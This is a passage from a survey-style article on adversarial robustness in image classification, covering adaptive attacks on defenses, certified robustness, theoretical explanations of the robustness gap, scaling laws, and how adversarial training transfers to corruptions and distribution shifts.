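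Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that more adversarial examples remained to be found. They restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different k-Winners-Take-All network, which its designers had also trained adversarially and reported to be 50.0% accurate under attack. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step to smooth out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

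*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) is a subtler case. It adds an operator before each nonlinear function in Bartoldson and colleagues' already trained network. If a value inside the network is close to its average over the training images, the operator replaces it with that average; otherwise it leaves the value alone. This was meant to block small variations that carry little information and that an attacker might exploit. Clean accuracy barely changed, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, a new leaderboard record.

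The operator's output is constant close to the average, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues added the operator after training because they knew the zero gradient would interfere with training. They then chose the width of the blocked range by searching for the highest robustness. Such a search can equally favour widths that stop adversarial examples from working or widths that stop the attack from finding them.

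RobustBench now lists 73.10% for this network, after a test that combined AutoAttack's version of PGD with BPDA. The network's apparent gain of 1.57 points over the original is now a loss of 0.61. Both networks' accuracies are upper limits, so the loss does not prove that the operator does harm, but the evidence that it helps is gone. The same happened with a second MeanSparse network. The original scored 71.07%, and the modified version scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but only 68.94% under the adaptive attack. AutoAttack's warning had not flagged either modified network.

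### Closing the gap from both sides

One network on the same leaderboard has a proven accuracy almost as high as its measured accuracy under attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained it with CROWN-IBP, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss so that robustness is easier to prove. The network mislabels 5,527 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without any attack. AutoAttack makes it mislabel another 1,209, which leaves 3,264, or 32.64%. Robustness is proven for 3,224 images, or 32.24%. Only 40 images remain undecided, so no future attack within the limit of 8/255 can lower the network's accuracy under attack by more than 0.40 points.

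The proof also gives a way to grade the attacks. A 200-step PGD attack had left this network with 34.29% accuracy, which is 205 more images than the proof covers. AutoAttack reduced that excess to 40 images.

An adversarially trained network usually has no such lower limit. For *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer network in several ways and ran a modern verifier on the resulting networks. The table compares two of their CIFAR-10 networks with the one from RobustBench, all at 8/255.

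| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided images per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP (RobustBench) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% | 40 |
| CROWN-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% | 18 |
| PGD (Mao and colleagues) | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% | about 3,600 |

The zero for the PGD network means that the verifier ran out of time, not that it found adversarial examples. It had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images and proved none of them robust. This is a small sample, since at 35.93% accuracy under attack, only three or four of those images would be expected to survive AutoAttack. Still, the network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between zero and 35.93%. The PGD network is far more accurate on unaltered images and looks slightly better under attack, but only the CROWN-IBP networks have a useful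 guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy.

### How far the leading figures can be trusted

Defenders of the leaderboard can reply that its best figures have hardly changed under further attack. Croce and colleagues found that the two best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by 0.03 points. Of the 99 entries in RobustBench's table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 16 have a best-known figure below AutoAttack's. The difference is 0.13 points or less for eleven of them. The other five fell by 0.37 to 11.10 points, and none is a single conventional network: they are the two MeanSparse networks, k-Winners-Take-All, a combination of two networks, and a network with a differential-equation layer.

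This is good evidence that AutoAttack ranks conventional adversarially trained networks fairly, and that a similar attack would lower the top networks' accuracy under attack by only a fraction of a point. Gains from adding an unusual component to a network deserve much more suspicion.

It is weaker evidence about true robust accuracy. In the other 83 entries the two figures are identical, but this may be only because nobody has submitted a stronger attack. The eleven small reductions all came from adding one more targeted attack. That attack is closely related to AutoAttack's second step, and methods that search in similar ways tend to miss the same adversarial examples. Repeated failures also do not give a probability that no adversarial example exists, because known attacks are not a random sample of possible ones.

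AutoAttack's estimates for the CROWN-IBP networks are very close to their true robust accuracy. But Mao and colleagues found that networks trained for provability have less fragmented loss surfaces, which probably makes it easier for an attack to find adversarial examples. AutoAttack may be less accurate on a large adversarially trained network, where there is no proof to check its estimate against. Of the 99 entries, only CROWN-IBP's lists a proved figure.

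## Why have more data and computing power not closed the gap?

Attacks lower the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 networks on test images by about 20 percentage points. On training images, this gap can disappear. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network with PGD until it fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack. On test images, it scored about 87% without an attack and 47% with one, so about half of the resistance it had learned on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

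Researchers have looked for the cause of the gap in the training procedure, the number of examples, the content of the images, the size of the networks and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Most of these explanations are based on theorems, so how well they explain failures on photographs depends on whether photographs meet the theorems' assumptions.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that longer adversarial training makes networks worse on test images, which rarely happens with ordinary training. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and reduced the size of the weight updates after 100 passes through the data. Test error under a PGD attack soon fell to 43.2%, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet the error rose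 from 62.7% to an average of 85.5%. This "robust overfitting" is separate from the collapse of one-step training.

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the best point in training. With this early stopping, plain PGD training matched the 43.4% error originally reported for TRADES. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its error reached 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. They picked the best point using the test images, which makes both methods look slightly better than they are. Larger networks overfitted as well. Of the other remedies they tried, only adding unlabelled images did better than early stopping, and not in every case.

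*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) attributes the decline to training images that are hard to classify. Test accuracy under attack begins to drop just as the network starts to fit these images, apparently by memorising them. But overfitting accounts for only about eight percentage points of the error on CIFAR-10, and the other 43 remain even with early stopping.

### How many examples robust learning needs

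Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 may simply be too small. They studied an artificial problem in which each example is a fixed pattern θ of d numbers, each about 1 in size, multiplied by a label y of +1 or −1, plus random noise:

x = yθ + noise.

The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a constant times d^¼. A learner who sees a single example can use yx as the weights of a linear classifier and label at least 99% of new examples correctly. If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, the learner needs about ε²√d examples to reach the same accuracy under attack. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning method does noticeably better than guessing.

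A learner who averages n examples gets weights equal to the true pattern θ plus leftover noise of about σ/√n per coordinate. On unaltered inputs, the effects of this noise largely cancel, but an attacker can make them add up by matching each change to the sign of its weight. The true pattern contributes about d to the score, while the leftover noise lets the attacker subtract about εdσ/√n. The learner is safe from this attack only when n is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d at the highest noise level.

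The same paper gives a counterexample in which every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. A classifier can then round each altered value back to the nearer of the two and needs no extra examples. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and rounding did reduce the number of examples needed for them. Colour photographs can't be rounded this way, but they aren't patterns with Gaussian noise either, so the √d result doesn't predict how many extra examples CIFAR-10 needs. The general claim fits later experience, since much of the leaderboard progress came from additional images.

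*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) prove that robust learning does not always need more data than ordinary learning. Both measure the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, v, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, about v/τ examples are enough to learn a predictor whose error under attack is τ. Up to a constant factor, ordinary learning needs as many in the worst case. Schmidt and colleagues' result is consistent with this because their problem is unusually easy without an attacker. One example is then enough, whereas the worst-case bound for linear classifiers with 3,072 input features is in the thousands.

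In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro constructed a family of classifiers with v = 1 for which every method that outputs one member of the family fails, including adversarial training. The 2026 algorithms instead train many classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Each classifier may have adversarial examples near the same image, but in different places, and an attacker needs one change that fools at least half of them. Montasser also proved that some families require 2^(v+1) − 1 training runs, or 2,047 for v = 10, no matter how many examples are available.

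These proofs assume that training finds the classifier that makes the fewest possible errors on its training examples when they are attacked. PGD training only approximates this. A deep network's VC dimension is also usually at least as large as its number of weights, far above CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether having adversarially trained networks vote would reduce robust overfitting.

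### Fragile features and the conflict with accuracy

More training data may not help if fragile patterns in the images predict the labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature f as any number computed from an image x, such as a score for how furry it looks. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is also robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that is not robust is called "non-robust".

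"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes two experiments on patterns that help a network classify images but that small changes to an image can alter. In the first, the researchers gave each CIFAR-10 training image a randomly chosen label and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. To a person, most of the altered images look mislabeled. A new network trained on them still classified the unaltered test images well. Only the adversarial changes connected the training images with their labels, so the changes must have contained patterns that also predict the labels of real photographs. In the second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy under attack.

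This explains why different networks share adversarial examples, since they learn the same patterns. It also suggests that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the network has to give up useful information. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), initially sceptical groups later replicated and extended the experiments. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to the definition of usefulness, arguing that a useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause, and they cite adversarial examples built by another researcher that contain no such features.

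Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data. In their artificial problem, each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and d weak features, each equal to ηy plus noise with standard deviation 1. With d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054, a single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sign of the weak features' average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, about 0.11, can shift that average so that a classifier relying on it is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Any classifier for this problem that errs on a share q of unaltered inputs can have at most 19q accuracy under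 attack, so 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs allows no more than 19% under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their problem is set up so that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) tested whether real images create the same conflict. In four image collections, the distance between the closest images with different labels was roughly three to seven times the usual perturbation limit, ε. If every cat image is at least 3ε from every dog image, an image within ε of a cat image is at least 2ε from any dog image, so some classifier is both accurate and robust on those images. The paper concludes that the conflict is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

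The measurement rules out a direct clash between labels within these collections. But Tsipras and colleagues' problem, where accuracy and robustness do conflict, would pass the same test. Among 60,000 examples of it, the closest pair with opposite labels would typically be more than thirty times the attacker's limit apart, because noise in thousands of features keeps any two examples far from each other. The conflict between accuracy and robustness appears on new examples. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* states that its results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, and it is still unknown whether photographs allow both.

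### The law of robustness

Another explanation is that networks have been too small. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the steepest rate at which a network's output can change as its input moves, so a network with a small L is hard to fool. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a network with p weights and n training examples of d numbers each. If the network's training error is lower than the noise in the labels by an amount g, which requires some memorising, then

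L ≥ constant × g × √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors. To memorise noisy labels with a moderate L, a network therefore needs more than about nd weights, which for CIFAR-10 is 154 million. The law gives only a minimum, and a larger network can still be easy to fool.

The proof requires some noise in the labels and a property of the inputs called isoperimetry. A function f with Lipschitz constant L must stay close to its mean on almost all inputs:

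P(|f(x) − mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. Gaussian noise has this property, but it is hard to check for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption. For arbitrary data, More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give the remaining bound as L of at least order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, 50,000^(1/3,072) is about 1.004, so this bound hardly restricts anything.

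The original law is also weak at this scale when actual constants are used. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves a version that applies only when ng² ≥ 4,096 × log(16/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With n = 50,000 examples, two labels and δ = 5%, g must be at least 0.69. Since training error cannot be negative, this would require random errors in at least 22% of the labels. A tighter proof might lower that figure, but for now the law describes how the number of weights needed grows and doesn't explain why any particular network fails.

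### Barriers from geometry and computation

Isoperimetry would also put adversarial examples close to almost every input. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. This function has L = 1 and is zero on every misclassified input. If such inputs make up a share μ of the data, the inequality above implies that the average distance to one is at most

√(2c · log(2/μ) / d).

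For Gaussian inputs scaled to a typical length of 1, c is 1. With d = 3,072 and a 1% error rate, the average distance is at most 0.059. Reducing the error rate to 0.01% raises the limit only to 0.080. These limits hold for any classifier, however much data and computation went into it.

However, the argument may not apply to photographs, which occupy a tiny and highly structured part of the space of possible images. Ilyas and colleagues object that theories of this kind often fail to match experimental results. The bound also concerns only whether adversarial examples exist. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separately addresses whether an attack can reach them.

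Computation is a further obstacle, because finding the exact worst change is NP-hard in general. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, found a way around this for Gaussian data. Their algorithm learns a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra input, a, which stands for a distance. The polynomial has to satisfy

‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a,

which means that moving the image by some distance cannot change the score faster than raising a by the same distance. Q(x, r) is then an upper bound on the score anywhere within distance r of x, and Q(x, −r) is a lower bound. The algorithm never has to search for the worst change. It enforces the condition on average and then smooths the polynomial to obtain reliable bounds.

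The resulting classifier is robust and nearly as accurate as the best robust classifier, though a non-robust classifier might be more accurate. Lange and colleagues measure robustness by a number K, chosen so that the chance of an input lying within distance r of the decision boundary is at most Kr. For small r, the running time is about d to the power K²/τ², where d is the number of values in each input and τ is the permitted loss of accuracy. This nearly matches the best known time for learning without robustness. For K = 1, τ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the algorithm would take roughly 10³⁴⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Robustness therefore need not make learning much slower in principle, but this method is far too slow to train an image classifier.

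Theory about adversarial training itself is much more limited. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that many analyses cover only linear models or networks whose weights barely move during training. Such networks provably remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, so they are poor models of the networks on the leaderboard.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Before training their record network, Bartoldson and colleagues investigated the question by training eight networks of the same design, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They measured the quality of the images by FID, which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The FID of their seven sets of images ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. The study took 238 training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

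They then fitted formulas that predict the test loss from the number of weights N, the number of images D and the image quality. For images of perfect quality, one of these is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images. Its first two terms shrink slowly as the number of weights (N) and the number of images (D) grow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Doing both takes about 370 times as much computation.

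Scaling cannot reduce the loss below 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results to convert loss to accuracy, and on that line a loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With synthetic images of the quality they had, the limit is about 84%. They estimate that reaching the human level, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their record network, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

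These are long extrapolations. A second formula fits the same experiments and has a constant of 0.52, which lowers the limit to about 87%. The law also covers only one network design and one training method, and Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has since beaten the record by 1.3 points. A better method could change the curve, but making progress by scaling up the existing one clearly takes a lot of computing power.

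*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found that robustness improves slowly with model size. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights reduced the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. That average covers random changes, masks and natural variations in images, which are much weaker tests than a search for the worst case.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

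The limit near 90% might come from the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong after AutoAttack had altered them. Three members of the research team labelled these altered images and were right about 64% of the time on average. If they also recognised the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%.

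The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image look clearly like something else. The rest showed nothing clearly recognisable.

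The study was small, and the participants were familiar with the project. They also made mistakes on the unaltered images, though fewer, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The figure of about 10% is their average error, while the stricter count of invalid images is 7.27% of the test set. The close match with the scaling law's limit is suggestive, but neither number is precise enough to make it strong evidence.

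If even a few images are invalid, a perfect score would require wrong answers. The benchmark assumes that no change within 8/255 alters the correct label, so if an altered photograph of a deer looks like a bird to everyone, a network must still label it "deer" to be marked correct. A network proved robust around the original photograph would also have to label the altered one "deer". Adversarial training may even reward such answers, since Bartoldson and colleagues show a training attack that made a horse look partly like a dog while the label stayed "horse".

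Most of the network's errors, 1,902 images or 19% of the test set, were on images that people could still recognise. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images from the benchmark, the network's accuracy under attack rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. The network's new score may be too high, because AutoAttack looks for any change that fools the network and does not try to keep the image recognisable. For some of the 727 photographs, there may be a different change within the limit that would fool the network but not people.

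## Does adversarial training help against inputs it was not trained on?

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of altered input, but networks in use also have to handle fog, tilted cameras and objects they have no label for. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) separates errors that an attacker causes from errors that arise because new inputs come from a different source than the training data. It counts adversarial training among the ways to make a network dependable with or without an attacker. If that is right, adversarial training should also help with outliers, meaning inputs unlike the training data.

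Adversarial training appears to help against only some kinds of input it was not trained on. The evidence comes mostly from image classifiers built between 2017 and 2021, so the exact figures are out of date. In these experiments, adversarial training often helped with noise and some kinds of blur, but it did little for rotated images and most natural changes in the data. It made networks worse at handling fog and low contrast, and its objective does not address objects from unknown classes. It can also make a network so insensitive to changes in the input that its answer stays the same when the correct label changes.

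### Noise, blur and weather

There is a geometric reason to expect some benefit, which Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) set out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose that a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and that the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel value. The nearest error is then at an ℓ2 distance of

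d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve to its left. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 away from the original, about 24 times as far. Ford and colleagues found that several deep networks came close to this formula, so a method that pushes the nearest error further away should also reduce errors in noise.

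They tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with many kinds of synthetic corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy for an ordinary network, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and a network trained on images with random noise.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
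| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy across the fifteen corruptions by 4.6 points but lowered accuracy on seven of them. At the highest severity, it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% for contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% for fog. A developer who looked only at the average would miss these losses.

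Adversarial training does not always improve accuracy on noisy images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network classified 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, while an ordinary network classified 96.9% correctly. The adversarially trained network's first layer ignores brightness below a threshold, which blocks every change an attacker is allowed to make to a black pixel, but this noise often exceeds the threshold.

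The perturbation limit used in training strongly affects accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network at several limits. Accuracy on corrupted images was about 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a limit of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual limit of 8/255, slightly worse than ordinary training. A higher limit reduces accuracy on clean images more, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The network that best resists attacks is therefore not the most accurate on images degraded by bad weather or a poor camera.

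At 1/255 the network's confidence also became more reliable. On corrupted images, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 16.6 to 10.8 percentage points.

Results on larger photographs are less encouraging. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, again especially for fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues object that earlier studies used published networks without adjusting the perturbation limit. But when they searched for the best limit themselves, on 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 47.5% to 47.7% with an ℓ∞ limit and to 48.4% with an ℓ2 limit.

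Training with random noise can also match or exceed adversarial training. On CIFAR-10-C, adding noise to half of the training images gave 85.0% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the best adversarially trained network. Noise training has a slight advantage here because the benchmark includes the same kind of noise, but it also takes less computation because it does not require an attack.

### Other kinds of attack

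An attacker who does not keep to the ℓ∞ limit can rotate or shift the image instead. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 2.8% and an adversarially trained one 6.0%. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one, scoring 1.2% against 26.0%.

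The usual gradient attack is also weak at finding harmful rotations and shifts. A 200-step gradient attack reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 62.7%, while taking the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 20.1%. Random tries work well because a rotation and a shift together have only three parameters, while gradient attacks get stuck on the loss's many small peaks. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained networks on the worst of ten random transformations, which raised accuracy over the 775 combinations to about 70%. Min-max training thus also helped against rotations, but only after the developers included them in the training.

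A network trained against one limit on pixel changes can still fail under another. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel, while an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of all the changes, so an attacker with an ℓ1 limit can change a few pixels a lot. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and its accuracy was 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks. When the attacker could choose between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 attack for each image, accuracy fell to 16.4%.

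Training on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image raised accuracy against both to 61.1%. A network trained only on ℓ1 attacks scored 66.2% against them, so one network could have reached 66.2% against both attacks if resisting both were no harder than resisting ℓ1 attacks alone.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, using Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem with one strong feature, which is +1 or −1, and 3,072 weak ones. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature's sign by using its whole limit on that feature, but can barely change the sum of the weak features, which is typically about 166 in size. The ℓ∞ attacker from the previous section, who can change every feature by 0.11, can reverse the sign of that sum but not of the strong feature. Any classifier for this problem has an average error of at least 50%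 across the two attacks, no better than always giving the same answer. The conflict is evidently less severe for photographs, since the network trained on both attacks still scored 61.1%.

A network trained against several kinds of attack can still be less accurate when an attacker combines them. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both ℓ∞ changes and rotations kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change.

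### Natural changes in the data

Many outliers are unaltered photographs taken in a different place or way from the training images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks on such images in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One of their test sets was ImageNetV2, a newly collected reproduction of the original ImageNet test set. Every ordinary network was less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original.

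A more accurate network usually does better on the new images too, so Taori and colleagues measured whether a network did better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They fitted a curve β to the results of 78 ordinary networks and defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the original test set).

If one network's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new images and another's falls from 90% to 76%, the second is still more accurate on those images, but the first has lost less than its starting accuracy would suggest.

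Resistance to PGD attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. For resistance to synthetic corruptions, it was slightly higher, at 0.24. Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural shifts, and its effect was small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

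Adversarial training did better on video. For each chosen frame, the testers looked at similar frames nearby and counted the worst answer. On two video collections, the adversarially trained networks were 6.7 and 4.9 points more accurate than predicted. The small changes between neighbouring frames resemble those the networks had trained on. But the training had also lowered their ordinary accuracy. Among networks of the common ResNet-50 design, the adversarially trained versions were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary ones.

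The clearest success was on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One network trained with PGD was 22.7 points more accurate than predicted and 5.7 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart. Taori and colleagues therefore don't rule out that particular kinds of robustness carry over to particular natural shifts, but they found no synthetic test that consistently predicted performance on natural ones.

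### Objects from unknown classes

A CIFAR-10 classifier must give one of its ten labels to every image, including a photograph of a house number. The best it can do for such a photograph is report low confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, cannot do this everywhere. These networks are built from units that output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one.

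Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the gap between the two highest scores grows in proportion to α. With two labels and a gap of 0.1α, the network's confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.1α)),

which is 52% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 50. As α grows further, it approaches 100%. The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights, so adversarial training offers no escape from it.

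The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, which can't grow without limit because their pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on photographs as well. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images and 80.0% on images of house numbers. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also accept 78.3% of the house numbers.

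Ordinary adversarial training does not address this, because every image it uses belongs to a known class and keeps its label. Hein and colleagues instead started from images of random noise, searched nearby for the ones on which the network was most confident, and trained it to be less confident on them. The share of house numbers accepted fell from 78.3% to 11.8%. For CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs from 100 other categories, the share fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%. The method helped with images that look very different from CIFAR-10 but did almost nothing for unfamiliar objects in similar-looking photographs.

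### When a stable answer is wrong

Adversarial examples exploit a network's reaction to changes it should ignore, but a network can also ignore changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that one can replace the recognisable content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's internal values. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist small changes are more vulnerable to this failure than ordinary networks.

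A network can be perfectly stable and wrong, as an example simplified from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows. Each picture consists of two numbers, "shape" and "background". Shape is 0.5 for a cat and −0.5 for a dog, and its sign alone determines the true label. Background is 1 or −1. In the dataset, 99% of cats have a background of 1 and 99% of dogs have −1, because of how the pictures were collected.

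A classifier that answers "cat" whenever background is positive is right 99% of the time. No change of up to 0.99 per number can reverse the sign of background, so its certified accuracy at that limit is also 99%. But lowering the shape of a cat at (0.5, 1) to −0.4 is within the limit and turns the picture into a dog, and the classifier still answers "cat".

The classifier can also fail without an attacker. Suppose that outside the dataset, the background matches the animal only 50.5% of the time. The classifier is then right only 50.5% of the time, even though all of its outputs are provably stable. For example, it labels a dog with a background of 1 as "cat", and it gives the same label to every input within 0.99 of that one.

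Real datasets contain similar shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image. This number is a fairly good sign of the digit 8 in that dataset, even after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, but it presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

To test the problem on real networks, they altered MNIST digits within ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 and 0.4 so that people would read a different digit. A program moved each digit towards the closest image of another digit, and one of the researchers edited further images by hand. Forty people labelled the results. At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

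Tramèr and colleagues also tested a digit classifier that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had trained for provable robustness, with a certified accuracy of 87% at that limit. On 100 automatically altered images, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people no longer read as the original digit.

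Ordinary networks did better on this test than adversarially trained ones. On the images that people labeled differently after changes within a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that limit never did. Networks did worse as the training limit increased, and even those trained at limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an ordinary network.

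These were small experiments on simple digits, with perturbation limits of 30% and 40% of the brightness range. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 3% of the range, perturbations can change the meaning of far fewer images, although the previous section described some whose meaning did change.

A smaller limit reduces this problem, but the network can still react to larger, harmless changes. A better measure of distance would solve both problems if it always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But with such a measure, copying the label of the nearest known example would classify any image correctly. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that finding the measure is as hard as the classification task itself.

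Adversarial training that also rotates and shifts the digits makes it harder for a network to rely on shortcuts. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the altered images, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

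## Does adversarial training secure game-playing agents, robots and language models?

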